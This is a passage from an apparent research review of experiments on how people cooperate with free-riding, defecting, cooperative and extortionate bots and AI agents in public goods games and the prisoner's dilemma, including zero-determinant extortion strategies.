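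Players also cut their contributions substantially when the others gave less than they had expected, but raised them only marginally when the others gave more. A bot that never contributes will keep disappointing players who expect a normal group member, at least until they adjust their expectations, and a generous bot can't fully offset the effect. This is consistent with the stronger influence of defection in the networks.

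This study also had few groups. Its 102 people formed 34 groups, split among four mixtures of types and two information conditions, or about four groups per combination. One result from the draft illustrates the risk of relying on so few. Conditional cooperators gave more in the first round when they knew that everyone in their group was a conditional cooperator, which the draft presents as a sign that people need to know there are no bad apples. The published version reports that its results were not sensitive to such information.

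In *How many bad apples does it take to spoil the whole barrel?*, Kerr, Rumble and colleagues (2009) also varied how many group members were likely to free-ride, and added a threat to exclude people who did not cooperate. The threat stopped people from following the example of a few free-riders, but not of many, such as a majority. Fairly ordinary social pressure therefore seems able to offset the temptation that a lone free-rider creates.

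### When people know about the bots

Most of these experiments hide the bot or the fact that it is free-riding. Yang and Yue (2019), in *Cooperation in an Assortative Matching Prisoners Dilemma Experiment with Pro-Social Dummies*, instead told groups of 14 students that two computer players had joined them and would either always cooperate or always defect. In fact, both always cooperated. The groups played 25 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and the experimenters paired players whose recent records of cooperation were similar.

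Cooperation averaged about 49% across the five groups with computer players, compared with 27% in five groups with the same pairing rule and no computer players. Yang and Yue suspect that the announced possibility of permanent defectors helped cooperation, because a player who defected risked being stuck with a defecting computer player. This reasoning depends on the pairing rule and would not apply to a public goods game, where everyone shares the pot with the free-rider however much they contribute.

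*A new sociology of humans and machines* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on groups of humans and bots, reports that a few hidden bots that always cooperate can raise cooperation, but that groups do no better than all-human groups when people can identify the bots. People may also be less influenced by a free-rider they know is a machine, in which case disclosing the bots would limit the damage. This is a guess, because the bots in those experiments were cooperative.

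Experiments with language-model agents do not yet show what happens to a group's contributions when one member is an agent that free-rides. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Hu, 2024), 1,152 people played social dilemmas with agents that were prompted to be selfish, cooperative or fair, and that could talk to them beforehand. People cooperated as much with the fair agents as with human partners, but less with the selfish and cooperative ones. Because people cooperated less even with the cooperative agents, selfishness cannot explain all of the low cooperation with selfish agents. Part of it may be the machine penalty, which is people's tendency to cooperate less with a partner they believe to be a machine. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) studied 975 people in groups that mixed humans and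 language-model bots, but the bots were more prosocial than the people.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Free-rider | Others in view | Feedback | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutzner and colleagues | Bot, always gives nothing | 3 | Group total, own payoff | No detectable drop |
| Suri and Watts | Bot, always gives nothing | 5 | Each neighbour's contribution | Drop in all five layouts |
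| Jordan and colleagues | People who happen to defect | About 4 at the start | Each neighbour's choice | Cooperators more likely to defect |
| De Oliveira and colleagues | People identified as selfish | 2 | Own payoff | Drop among conditional cooperators |

A shortage of data cannot explain the whole disagreement, because people in Mutzner and colleagues' experiment do seem to have responded less to others' contributions. If people in the four-player groups had matched each other with the slope of 0.57 implied by Suri and Watts, the gap between the free-riding and the fully contributing bot would have been about 31 tokens per person, and Mutzner and colleagues would almost certainly have detected it.

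Dilution doesn't explain the difference between the results either, because the bot supplied a larger share of what each person was reacting to in the experiment with no detectable effect (one third) than in the one with a clear effect (one fifth).

Individual feedback is a more plausible explanation, because seeing a particular neighbour give nothing round after round may provoke people when a low total would not. But de Oliveira and colleagues found an effect without individual feedback, and blurring individual decisions made no significant difference in the human experiment mentioned earlier. None of the four experiments varied the feedback while keeping the free-rider the same, so the effect of feedback remains uncertain.

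The choice of participants may matter just as much. De Oliveira and colleagues selected conditional cooperators and measured how they reacted. An ordinary sample also includes free-riders, who have little left to withdraw, and people whose giving barely depends on what others give. Its average response will therefore be weaker even if its conditional cooperators react just as strongly. The slopes also come from different methods. Suri and Watts planted the contributions whose effect they measured, whereas the slope of 0.19 comes from a regression that gives each person their own baseline, which can absorb part of a lasting reaction to a group that gives little throughout.

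To settle the question, an experiment would need to use the same free-riding bot throughout, show individual contributions to some groups and only the total to others, and include all-human groups for comparison. It would also need about 75 groups for each strategy, nearly three times as many as Mutzner and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting the 7-token gap that the regression slopes predict between a fully contributing and a free-riding bot. Comparing the free-riding bot with a human member would take around 400, because the expected gap is only about 3 tokens.

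## Does dealing with a defecting machine change how people treat each other?

The experiments with free-riding bots measured how people behaved while the bot was still in their group. People who have played against a bot might also cooperate less with others afterward. When an earlier partner changes how someone treats a new one, the effect is called a spillover, and here it would harm people who never met the bot.

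In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) tested for spillovers in two preregistered experiments with 4,171 American adults. Each participant played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with one partner, then ten more with a new partner they knew was a real person. The first partner was always a simple program, but Harrell and Traeger told some participants it was a robot and others it was another participant. Depending on the condition, the program always cooperated, always defected, chose at random, or played tit for tat (cooperating at first, then copying the participant's last move). Because the robot and the supposed human followed the same four strategies, the design separates the effect of the first partner's behavior from the effect of what participants thought it was.

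### After a partner that always defected

Harrell and Traeger report their results as odds ratios. The odds of cooperating are the chance of cooperating divided by the chance of defecting, so someone who cooperates 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. An odds ratio divides the odds in one condition by the odds in another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. A ratio of 0.48 cuts the odds roughly in half but would reduce the chance of cooperating by less, from 80% to 66% or from 50% to 32%. These ratios also come from a model that gives each person their own baseline, which usually makes the effect look larger than the gap between average cooperation rates.

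In the first experiment, people whose first partner had always defected were at first about as cooperative toward the new person as people whose first partner had chosen at random. They then became less cooperative than that group, with an odds ratio of 0.66 per round. A single change of that size would lower a 50% chance of cooperating to 40%. The gap was detectable from the third round and lasted to the end.

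A partner that chooses at random also defects often, so it is a low baseline for comparison. People whose first partner had played tit for tat began with odds of cooperating about three times as high as people who had faced the random partner. Replacing a reciprocating partner with a defector therefore reduces cooperation more than the ratio of 0.66 suggests.

The first experiment probably also exaggerated the spillover by pairing people who had been through the same condition. Two people who had both faced a defector could each react to the other's low cooperation. The second experiment paired people regardless of condition. The defector still had an effect, but the ratio was 0.88 per round and the gap appeared by the fourth round. The harm from a defector lasted, while the benefit of a cooperative first partner faded by about the middle of the ten rounds.

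Harrell and Traeger's model also adjusts for how often each participant cooperated in the first ten rounds. The first partner had already influenced that behaviour, so the adjustment removes any spillover that works through habit. It may also hide an immediate drop in cooperation. Someone who cooperated five times with a constant defector is probably more cooperative by nature than someone who cooperated five times with a random partner, but the model treats them as alike. The estimates are therefore more likely to be too small than too large.

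A defector's effect on how people treated their next partner did not differ detectably between people who thought the defector was a robot and people who thought it was human. This is surprising because people had treated the two differently while playing against them. They cooperated less with robots overall, but they grew more tolerant of defecting robots than of defecting humans. By the seventh round of the first experiment, they cooperated more with a robot that always defected than with a supposed human that did the same, and the second experiment found a similar trend. Harrell and Traeger suggest that people may have been trying to coax the robot into cooperating, or that they accepted behaviour from it that they would not accept from a person.

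### After any bot at all

Believing that the first partner was a robot reduced later cooperation whatever the robot had done. The odds ratio was 0.48 in the first experiment and 0.74 in the second. For someone who would otherwise cooperate half the time, these ratios correspond to cooperating 32% and 43% of the time.

One possible reason for the lower cooperation is that people who had just played a robot doubted that the next partner was real. In the first experiment, they rated the new partner as slightly less likely to be a real person, by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. In the second experiment, these ratings did not differ overall but cooperation was still lower, so doubt about the partner cannot be the whole explanation.

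Harrell and Traeger also tested whether reduced empathy explained the effect. In the second experiment, participants answered seven questions about their empathy for the first partner after learning what it was but before playing. People expecting a robot scored 0.91 points lower. Adjusting for empathy moved the odds ratio for having played a robot from 0.74 to 0.82, which means that empathy accounts for about a third of the effect. That estimate is uncertain because the experiment randomized the label but not empathy, and people who are empathetic by nature may both report more empathy and cooperate more.

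A bot's cooperative behavior can outweigh the effect of its label. In the second experiment, multiplying the ratios for tit for tat (1.93) and the robot label (0.74) gives about 1.4, so people who had played a reciprocating robot were initially more cooperative than people who had played a supposed human choosing at random. A reciprocating human partner would still have led to more cooperation. However, the robot was only a picture on a screen that followed a fixed rule, and an agent that can talk might have a different effect.

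### Unfair algorithms and punishment

People can also become less willing to enforce fair behaviour. *AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung and colleagues, 2025) found that people treated unfairly by an AI were less likely than people treated unfairly by a human to act prosocially toward other people afterwards, for example by punishing a human wrongdoer. Its four experiments had 2,425 participants. One used real incentives and found the effect even when the later decision took place in a different context.

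The proposed explanation is blame. Zhang and colleagues found that people blame an AI less than a human for the same unfair behaviour, and that this weakens their desire to punish unfairness later. A possible reason for the milder reaction is that people see AI as unemotional. *For Me or Against Me*, which reports six experiments on favourable and unfavourable decisions, found that this perception led people to consider an unfavourable decision fairer when it came from an AI. Pointing out that AI can be biased reduced the difference in perceived fairness.

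Harrell and Traeger point out that the experiments by Zhang and colleagues had no neutral or prosocial AI for comparison. People might have become less willing to punish after dealing with any AI, just as they became less cooperative after playing any robot. Less punishment also harms a group only if the punishment would have prevented more harm than it caused.

### The machine penalty

People cooperate less with partners they believe are machines, a difference called the machine penalty. It is hard to measure with real machines, because people may be reacting to how the machine plays. *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) therefore used only human players. The 1,988 participants played a public goods game in groups of four for 20 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round and a multiplier of 1.6. In some groups,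 the researchers told every member that the other three were machines.

After each round, members of some groups could also pay 4 tokens to reward another member with 12 or punish them by taking away 12. The table shows how much less people gave when they thought their partners were machines.

| What players could see and do | Machine penalty in tokens (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| See the group's total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
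| See each member's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| See contributions and reward | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| See contributions and punish | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| See contributions and either reward or punish | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards alone and punishments alone raised contributions but did not remove the penalty. Only the combination did, although the interval still includes a penalty of up to 2.3 tokens. Makovi and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. When only rewards were available, people who had received two or three rewards from supposed machines tended to cut their next contribution, as if testing whether they could keep earning rewards while contributing less. They stopped doing so when the others could also punish them.

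Removing the penalty did not maximise earnings. Participants earned an average bonus of $4.21 when they could only reward and $3.83 when they could reward or punish. Each reward cost the giver 4 tokens and gave the recipient 12, a net gain of 8 for the group, and people gave fewer rewards when they could also punish. The supposed machines were people, so humans kept the whole gain. If the machines were real, a person who rewarded one would still pay 4 tokens, but the 12 would go to its owner.

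The measured penalty probably also includes some contagion, because all four members of a "machine" group believed they were playing with machines, and each saw a total that the others' reluctance had lowered. In other groups, the researchers described only one or two of the other players as machines, and people gave as much as in groups they thought were all human. This fits Mutzner and colleagues' finding that labelling a single bot as an AI made little difference. If one agent joins a group of people, its behaviour is therefore likely to matter more than its label.

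### Exploiting machines that cooperate

People might withhold cooperation from machines because they expect them to defect, or because they feel free to exploit them. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) distinguished these explanations in nine experiments by recording both people's expectations and their choices. The AI partners imitated choices that humans had made in the same games.

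The clearest result came from a trust game. The first player could end the game with 30 points for each side or let the second player decide. The second player could then give each side 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. 75% of second players chose the even split when the first player was human, but only 34% did when it was an AI. Second players expected the AI to cooperate about as often as a human (83% compared with 79%). People who moved first were also as willing to take a chance on an AI as on a human.

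In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, 49% of participants cooperated with a human and 36% with an AI. But in a game where defecting against a cooperator would have cost them points, people cooperated with both about equally. This suggests they defected against the AI mainly to gain points, not to beat it. In another game, where a partner could do the participant a pure favour, 43% returned the favour to a human and 22% to an AI. Those who exploited the AI reported feeling less guilty than those who exploited a human, but the groups had only 40 and 28 people, respectively.

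The reluctance to cooperate may be partly reasonable, since a program has no use for money. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reports that participants in a 1,198-person experiment cared considerably more about a machine's payoff when they knew that a human would receive it. Harrell and Traeger told participants nothing about who would receive the robot's earnings. But Karpus and colleagues told participants that the AI earned money for an institution, and the participants still exploited it in the trust game. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* reports that such exploitation does not occur in every culture. The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) concludes that the direction of AI's effect on cooperation depends on the setting.

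If people exploit generous agents, developers have a reason to make agents less generous. Karpus and colleagues warn that machines that learn from such encounters could also begin to predict less cooperation and cooperate less in return. The way people treat cooperative agents might then partly explain why later agents are exploitative. The experiments did not test this, because their AI agents did not learn from the participants.

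### Reputation and shared norms

How people treat a machine also affects how much others trust them. Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023), in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, studied this in a small artificial society. A helper could split money with a beneficiary who had none. A punisher could pay to halve the money of a helper who refused. A trustor learned what the helper or punisher had done and chose how much money to send them. The money tripled on the way, and the recipient chose how much to return.

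People shared with a human beneficiary 86% of the time but with a bot only 59%. Refusing to share with a bot also did less damage to their reputation. Trustors sent 27% of their money to people who had refused a bot and 14% to people who had refused a human. Participants who could punish refusals punished 27% of those who refused a bot and 48% of those who refused a human. Punishing someone on a bot's behalf gained the punisher hardly any extra trust.

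When the bot was the one refusing to share with a human, however, punishers punished the bot 42% of the time and a human 48%, a difference that could easily be chance. People may blame machines less, as Zhang and colleagues found, but still be about as willing to pay to punish them.

Makovi and colleagues attribute part of the lower trust to uncertainty about what others consider right. In one of their studies, participants who believed that more people agreed on the duty to share placed more trust in helpers who shared than in helpers who refused. Participants generally underestimated this agreement, and correcting them had mixed results. In one follow-up, telling trustors that 93% of people thought helpers should share raised the trust that bots gained by sharing with humans from 44 to 55 percentage points. In another, a similar message raised the trust that humans gained by sharing with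 bots from 37 to 46 points. Neither effect appeared in the other study. Both analyses included only people who believed the message, who may have been more trusting to begin with.

### What people expect, say and do

Some participants misjudge machines after playing with them. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) put three people and three artificial agents in each group without revealing which were which. Every player began with 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributed less than 120 in total, everyone had a 90% chance of losing whatever they had left.

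Afterwards, 80% of people in failed groups said that the humans had contributed more, although the agents had given very slightly more. In successful groups, 48% said so, although the agents had given about 8% more. Fernández Domingos and colleagues conclude that people wrongly expect agents to contribute less. However, the 80% is only 12 of 15 people, and across all groups 28 of 48 gave this answer, which is not clearly more than half. The question was also about past behaviour, so people in failed groups may have been looking for someone to blame. Karpus and colleagues asked for predictions about a specific game and found no such pessimism.

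In other groups, people chose or configured an agent to play for them. About 87% of these groups reached the target, compared with 67% of all-human groups, though there were only 8 to 15 groups of each kind. Only about 8% of the people who configured their own agent had it contribute nothing throughout.

Researchers in this area use the word "trust" for survey answers, which have no money at stake, for people's guesses about how others behave or what they think, and for choices that put money at risk.

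| Experiment | Survey answer | Belief | Choice with money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrell and Traeger | Empathy toward the partner | Whether the partner was real | Cooperation with the new partner |
| Karpus and colleagues | Guilt | Whether the partner would cooperate | Cooperation, including risky first moves |
| Makovi and colleagues (2023) | Hypothetical trust | How many people share a norm | Money sent by trustors |
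| Makovi and colleagues (2025) | – | – | Contributions, rewards and punishments |
| Fernández Domingos and colleagues | Willingness to delegate again | Who had contributed more | Contributions |

Measures of people's attitudes and behavior toward machines often give different results. In the experiment with selfish, cooperative and fair language-model agents, reported in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), people rated the cooperative agents as more trustworthy than humans but cooperated with them less. In *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* (Verginer, Vaccario and Ronzani, 2025), 1,997 people played a game in which the less popular option pays more. Telling people that their opponents were bots changed their beliefs about the opponents but barely changed their choices. In *Comparing discriminatory behavior against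 AI and humans*, survey attitudes toward AI did not predict how people divided resources.

The spillover experiments do not show whether a defecting machine makes people trust each other less. Harrell and Traeger measured the drop in cooperation but did not ask participants what they expected the new partner to do.

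## Can an agent exploit people while appearing to cooperate?

An extortionate strategy rewards people for cooperating but keeps the larger share, whereas a program that always defects gives them no reason to keep cooperating. In *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) proved that many simple rules can force an unfair split in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Researchers had generally assumed that no such rule existed.

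### Four probabilities and a straight line

Each of these strategies consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Later experiments used one such strategy, (0.692, 0, 0.538, 0). A program with this strategy cooperates 69.2% of the time after both players cooperated and 53.8% of the time after it defected against a cooperator. It defects in the first round and whenever the other player defected in the previous round.

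Mutual defection pays 1 point in the version of the game described earlier, so a player's surplus is its average score minus 1. An extortionate strategy forces the two players' surpluses into a fixed ratio, whatever the other player does:

own score − 1 = factor × (other player's score − 1)

The factor is 3 in this example. Press and Dyson proved the result by choosing the probabilities so that a determinant in the formula for the scores equals zero, which is why such strategies are called zero-determinant strategies. The following table shows more simply why this works. C means cooperate and D means defect, with the program's move first.

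| Last round | Program's surplus | Person's surplus | Program's surplus − 3 × person's | Divided by 13 | Program's next chance of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 2 | 2 | −4 | −0.308 | 0.692 |
| C, D | −1 | 4 | −13 | −1 | 0 |
| D, C | 4 | −1 | 7 | 0.538 | 0.538 |
| D, D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a round in which the program cooperated counts as 1 and a round in which it defected counts as 0, the fifth column is the difference between that number and the program's chance of cooperating in the next round. For example, after mutual cooperation the number is 1 and the chance is 0.692, so they differ by 0.308. Over a long game these differences must average out to zero, because the program can only stop cooperating about as often as it starts. The fourth column is 13 times the fifth, so it must also average zero, which means the program's average surplus is three times the person's.

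In a game of limited length, the changes don't cancel exactly. On average, the program's total surplus can exceed three times the person's by up to 9 points, or 0.15 points a round over 60 rounds and 0.02 over 500. Ichinose and Masuda (2018), in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*, calculated how likely another round must be for such strategies to exist. With the payoffs used here, a factor of 3 requires at least a 69% chance of another round, so extortion is possible in games that last only a few rounds on average.

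Suppose a person always cooperates with this program. If x is the share of rounds in which the program cooperates, then x = 0.692x + 0.538(1 − x), so x is 63.6%. The program earns 3 points in those rounds and 5 in the others, for an average of 3.73. The person earns 3 or 0, for an average of 1.91. The surpluses are 2.73 and 0.91, a ratio of 3. Other ways of playing give different scores but the same ratio:

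| What the person does | Program's score | Person's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 | 5.64 |
| Cooperates every second round | 2.73 | 1.58 | 4.31 |
| Copies the program's last move | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A person who always copies the program's last move ends up in permanent mutual defection, usually within a few rounds, because neither side starts cooperating again. Copying keeps the person from earning less than the program, but it loses all the gains from cooperation.

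If the person always cooperates, extortion mostly transfers points from the person to the program. Compared with mutual cooperation, the person loses 1.09 points a round and the program gains 0.73, so the pair loses only 0.36 of its 6 points. If the person never cooperates, the pair loses another 3.64 points, so nearly all of the possible loss of welfare comes from resistance to extortion.

A milder program with a factor of 1.5 cooperates 85% of the time with a person who always cooperates, and earns 3.31 to the person's 2.54. A very large factor lets the program earn up to 4.33 but leaves the person barely more than 1 and therefore almost no reason to cooperate.

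Press describes the discovery in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012). He was running a computer search for stable strategies, and his code kept crashing because it only worked when a player's strategy affected that player's own score. Some opponents use zero-determinant strategies that fix the other player's score at a chosen level between 1 and 3, whatever that player does.

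Press and Dyson predicted that the outcome would depend on the kind of opponent. In their simulations, opponents that simply adjusted their play to raise their own score always ended up giving the extortioner its maximum score. For an opponent that realises the extortioner might change its behaviour, the game resembles an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Refusing lowers both players' scores but may persuade the extortioner to demand less, unless the extortioner is a fixed program that nobody is watching.

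### How people responded

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) reported the first test with people. Sixty German students each played 60 rounds against one of four programs and earned 10 cents per point. The experimenters did not tell them whether their opponent was a person or a computer. Two programs were extortionate, with extortion factors of 3 and 1.5. The other two were generous. They also rewarded cooperation, but whenever the pair fell short of full cooperation, the program lost more than the person did.

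People cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with the extortionate programs and 67.7% with the generous ones. Both extortionate programs earned more than the people they played against, as the mathematics guarantees, but less than the generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people playing against extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one of the 30 playing against generous programs.

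In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) assigned 256 students in Hangzhou to eight conditions. These varied the program the students played against (strong extortion or strong generosity), the length of the game (60 or 500 rounds) and whether students were told that they were playing a computer. Extortion earned more than generosity only when students played 500 rounds and knew they were playing a computer. It then averaged 2.943 points a round, compared with 2.263 for generosity. Students cooperated at similar rates with both programs, 68% and 65%.

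The total also includes the person's score, which can be estimated from the program's score using the straight-line relation. Participants' earnings in the 2014 experiment provide a check on this method. Those facing strong extortion earned €17.65 on average, including a €10 fee for showing up, which works out to 1.28 points a round. The line predicts 1.31. Those facing strong generosity averaged 2.80 points a round, compared with a predicted 2.79. The scores in the experiment by Wang and colleagues also followed the predicted lines. In the next table, the people's scores for the two strong programs in the 2014 experiment come from their earnings, and the other four are estimates from the line. Efficiency runs from 0 for mutual defection to 1 for mutual cooperation.

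| Experiment and program | Program's score | Person's score | Total | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, strong extortion | 1.92 | 1.28 | 3.20 | 0.30 |
| 2014, mild extortion | 2.08 | 1.72 | 3.80 | 0.45 |
| 2014, mild generosity | 2.35 | 2.57 | 4.92 | 0.73 |
| 2014, strong generosity | 2.37 | 2.80 | 5.17 | 0.79 |
| 2016, 500 rounds with a known computer, extortion | 2.94 | 1.65 | 4.59 | 0.65 |
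| 2016, 500 rounds with a known computer, generosity | 2.26 | 2.75 | 5.02 | 0.75 |

Even where extortion was the more profitable strategy, it reduced welfare. The extortionate program earned about 0.7 points more per round than the generous one, but the person playing against it earned about 1.1 points less. The person's earnings fell by 40%, and the pair's total fell by less than 10%.

The program achieved this without looking very cooperative. Judging from the scores and cooperation rates, it cooperated in roughly 43% of rounds, while people cooperated in 68%. Half of the extortionate programs averaged more than the 3 points that constant mutual cooperation would have given them.

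### Costly refusal or slow learning

People facing extortion in the 2014 experiment could have earned more by cooperating more. Hilbe and colleagues interpret their reluctance as a form of punishment. Against strong extortion, each drop of 10 percentage points in a person's cooperation rate reduced their own earnings by about 1.1 cents a round and the program's by about 2.9 cents. The program's loss was about 2.6 times the person's, a ratio similar to those in experiments where players can pay to fine each other. Unlike people who stop contributing to a public goods game, these participants lost money by refusing to cooperate, so simple greed can't explain their behavior.

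But people may not have known that it lowered their own scores. The program's moves are partly random, and 60 rounds may be too few to discover that cooperating raises one's score. Weaker incentives can't explain the difference between the programs, because switching from constant defection to constant cooperation would raise a person's score by more against strong extortion (0.91 points a round) than against strong generosity (0.77). But this gain is harder to discover against the extortionate program. After mutual defection, the generous program sometimes cooperates in the next round, while the extortionate one never does, so the person has to cooperate first and earn nothing in that round.

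Ordinary reciprocity may explain much of the gap in cooperation between the extortionate and generous programs, without deliberate punishment or slow learning. Participants in the 2014 experiment cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% of the time after it had defected. If everyone had followed these two rates against all four programs, they would have cooperated in about 37% of rounds with the extortionate programs and 63% with the generous ones, which is about three quarters of the observed gap. The calculation does not explain why people reciprocate, which could be out of habit or a wish for fairness. Nor does it explain why cooperation with the generous programs kept rising, from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten.

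The experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that both time and motives affect whether people cooperate with an extortionate program. Over 500 rounds, cooperation rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100 among people who knew they were playing a computer, but it fell among those who did not. If slow learning were the only obstacle, both groups should have learned to cooperate. Knowing was not enough in the short game, however, where people still cooperated less with the extortionate program than with the generous one, and the two programs earned about the same.

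People who learned that their opponent was a computer may have behaved differently because they did not expect fairness from a machine or saw no point in punishing one. The instructions also described it as a "fixed computer program", so participants had reason to think that refusing would not change its behaviour. People might therefore resist an AI agent more than they resisted this program if they knew it was a machine but believed they could influence it. Wang and colleagues also ask whether people would respond the same way to a human who used a fixed strategy.

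McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, reanalysed the 2014 data and favour the fairness explanation. They compared two simulated learners. One changed its strategy only when this raised its own score. The other tried to raise the pair's total when the two scores were close, and to reduce the difference when they were far apart. The selfish learner came to cooperate with both the strongly generous and the strongly extortionate program, while the fairness-minded learner did not cooperate fully with the extortionate one. Real people at first cooperated 31% of the time with both programs, but by the last three rounds they cooperated 85% of the time with the generous program and only 33% with the extortionate one.

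This counts against purely selfish learning, though the simulated learners could compare the expected scores of different strategies, which people have to estimate from a few dozen noisy rounds. McAvoy and colleagues also argue that the gap between the programs disappears when people know they face a computer, as the fairness explanation would predict. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the gap disappeared over 500 rounds but not over 60, so people who know they face a computer could still be selfish and slow to learn.

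### When the extortioner is a person

Refusing could be worthwhile if the extortioner can respond to it. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019) describes an experiment in which 102 students played 49 rounds in pairs. Some pairs played an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. In the others, either one chosen player or both players, depending on the condition, could win a €10 bonus by earning at least 10% more than their partner.

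The €10 bonus reduced cooperation from 55% to 35% of moves and raised mutual defection from 24% to about 45% of rounds. It made little difference whether one or both players could win it. A pair lost about €4 over the game, before counting the bonus. Becks and Milinski found that the players who behaved most like extortioners earned less from the game than players in the most generous pairs in games without a bonus, so extortion paid only because of the bonus. Their partners often defected in response, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative.

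Some of these players may not have been extortioners in the strict sense, and Becks and Milinski acknowledge that the behaviour does not exactly match the mathematical definition. They selected players who had earned at least 10% more than their partners and then tested whether their scores showed the extortion pattern, so the selection itself made that pattern more likely to appear. The effect of the bonus on cooperation and earnings does not depend on this classification. That effect also suggests a risk for AI agents, since rewarding an agent for outperforming others, rather than for what it earns, gives it a reason to accept lower total earnings.

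People did notice how their partners had treated them. They rated whether they would play with the same partner again on a scale from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all). They gave generous players an average of 2.0. They gave extortioners 5.1 when only the extortioner could win the bonus, and a nearly neutral 3.5 when both players could.

Extortion became more common when one player had power over the others. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016), a central player played a separate prisoner's dilemma with each of two others. In some groups, the central player could replace one of them every ten rounds with a third person, who earned nothing while waiting. Thirteen of 29 central players with this power behaved like extortioners, compared with one of 17 without it.

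The extortioners earned 27.1 cents per interaction and their partners 16.1. In groups where the central player had the same power but did not extort, both sides earned 22.1. Mutual defection pays 10 cents, and the extortioners' earnings above that amount were 2.8 times their partners', close to the factor of 3 in the strong program. The combined earnings hardly changed, at 43.2 cents with an extortioner and 44.2 without. Central players tended to replace people who cooperated less, so partners stood to lose money by refusing to cooperate. As a result, extortion led to inequality rather than a collapse in cooperation.

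Averages per interaction leave out the time people spent waiting. The least cooperative partner of an extortioner earned €4.59 over the whole game, while the least cooperative partner of another central player earned €7.53. An AI agent dealing with many interchangeable customers or suppliers for a large company could hold a similar position to these central players, although nobody in this experiment played against a machine.

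D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, also found that people try to extort each other. They succeeded only in games where extortion can be part of a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In the other games, attempts at extortion caused cooperation to break down.

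### Extorting a whole group

Extortion also works in larger groups, as Hilbe, Wu and colleagues (2015) note in *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*. Pan, Hao and colleagues (2015) showed in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game* that a player in a repeated public goods game can set the ratio of its own payoff to the others' combined payoff. When the group or the multiplier is small, the player can also fix the others' combined payoff.

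Such a strategy can be simple. In the earlier group of three people and a bot, each player has 100 tokens and the multiplier is 1.5. Suppose each player contributes either everything or nothing. The bot contributes with a probability of one seventh for each person who contributed in the last round, so if all three did, the probability is three sevenths. This makes it look like a rather stingy conditional cooperator. If nobody contributes, everyone keeps their 100 tokens. The bot's average gain above that baseline is always three times the people's average gain.

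| | Bot | Each person | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes | 150 | 150 | 600 |
| People contribute, bot extorts | 185.7 | 128.6 | 571.4 |
| People contribute, bot never does | 212.5 | 112.5 | 550 |
| Nobody contributes | 100 | 100 | 400 |

Extortion works less well here than in a pair, where an extortioner makes cooperation the other player's best reply. Cooperation is the best reply to this bot only for the three people acting together, because each person still gains by free-riding on the other two. Someone who contributes 100 tokens gets 37.5 back from the pot. The contribution also raises the bot's chance of contributing in the next round by about 14 percentage points, which is worth another 5.4 tokens on average, but the person is still about 57 tokens worse off.

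The size of the group also limits how much the extortioner can demand. With a multiplier of 1.5, the extortioner's gain must stay below 9 times the others' average gain in a group of four, and this limit falls toward 3 times in very large groups.

People have a stronger reason to make up for someone else's low contribution when their group must reach a threshold. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which groups played three collective-risk games of ten rounds each. Every player had €40 per game, and the group had to contribute half of its combined money. If it fell short, everyone had a 90% chance of losing whatever they had left. Some groups had six players and some had 18. In a third condition, 18 players formed six teams of three, each with a representative who made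 its decisions. Teams elected their representatives after the first and second games.

Milinski and colleagues called players selfish if they gave less than half their money. By the third game, the other players fully covered the selfish players' shortfall in 13 of the 15 six-player groups and 10 of the 15 groups with representatives, but in only 7 of the 15 groups with 18 independent players. In one six-player group, three selfish players gave €44 instead of €60. The other three covered the missing €16, so the group reached its target while the selfish players kept more money than the others.

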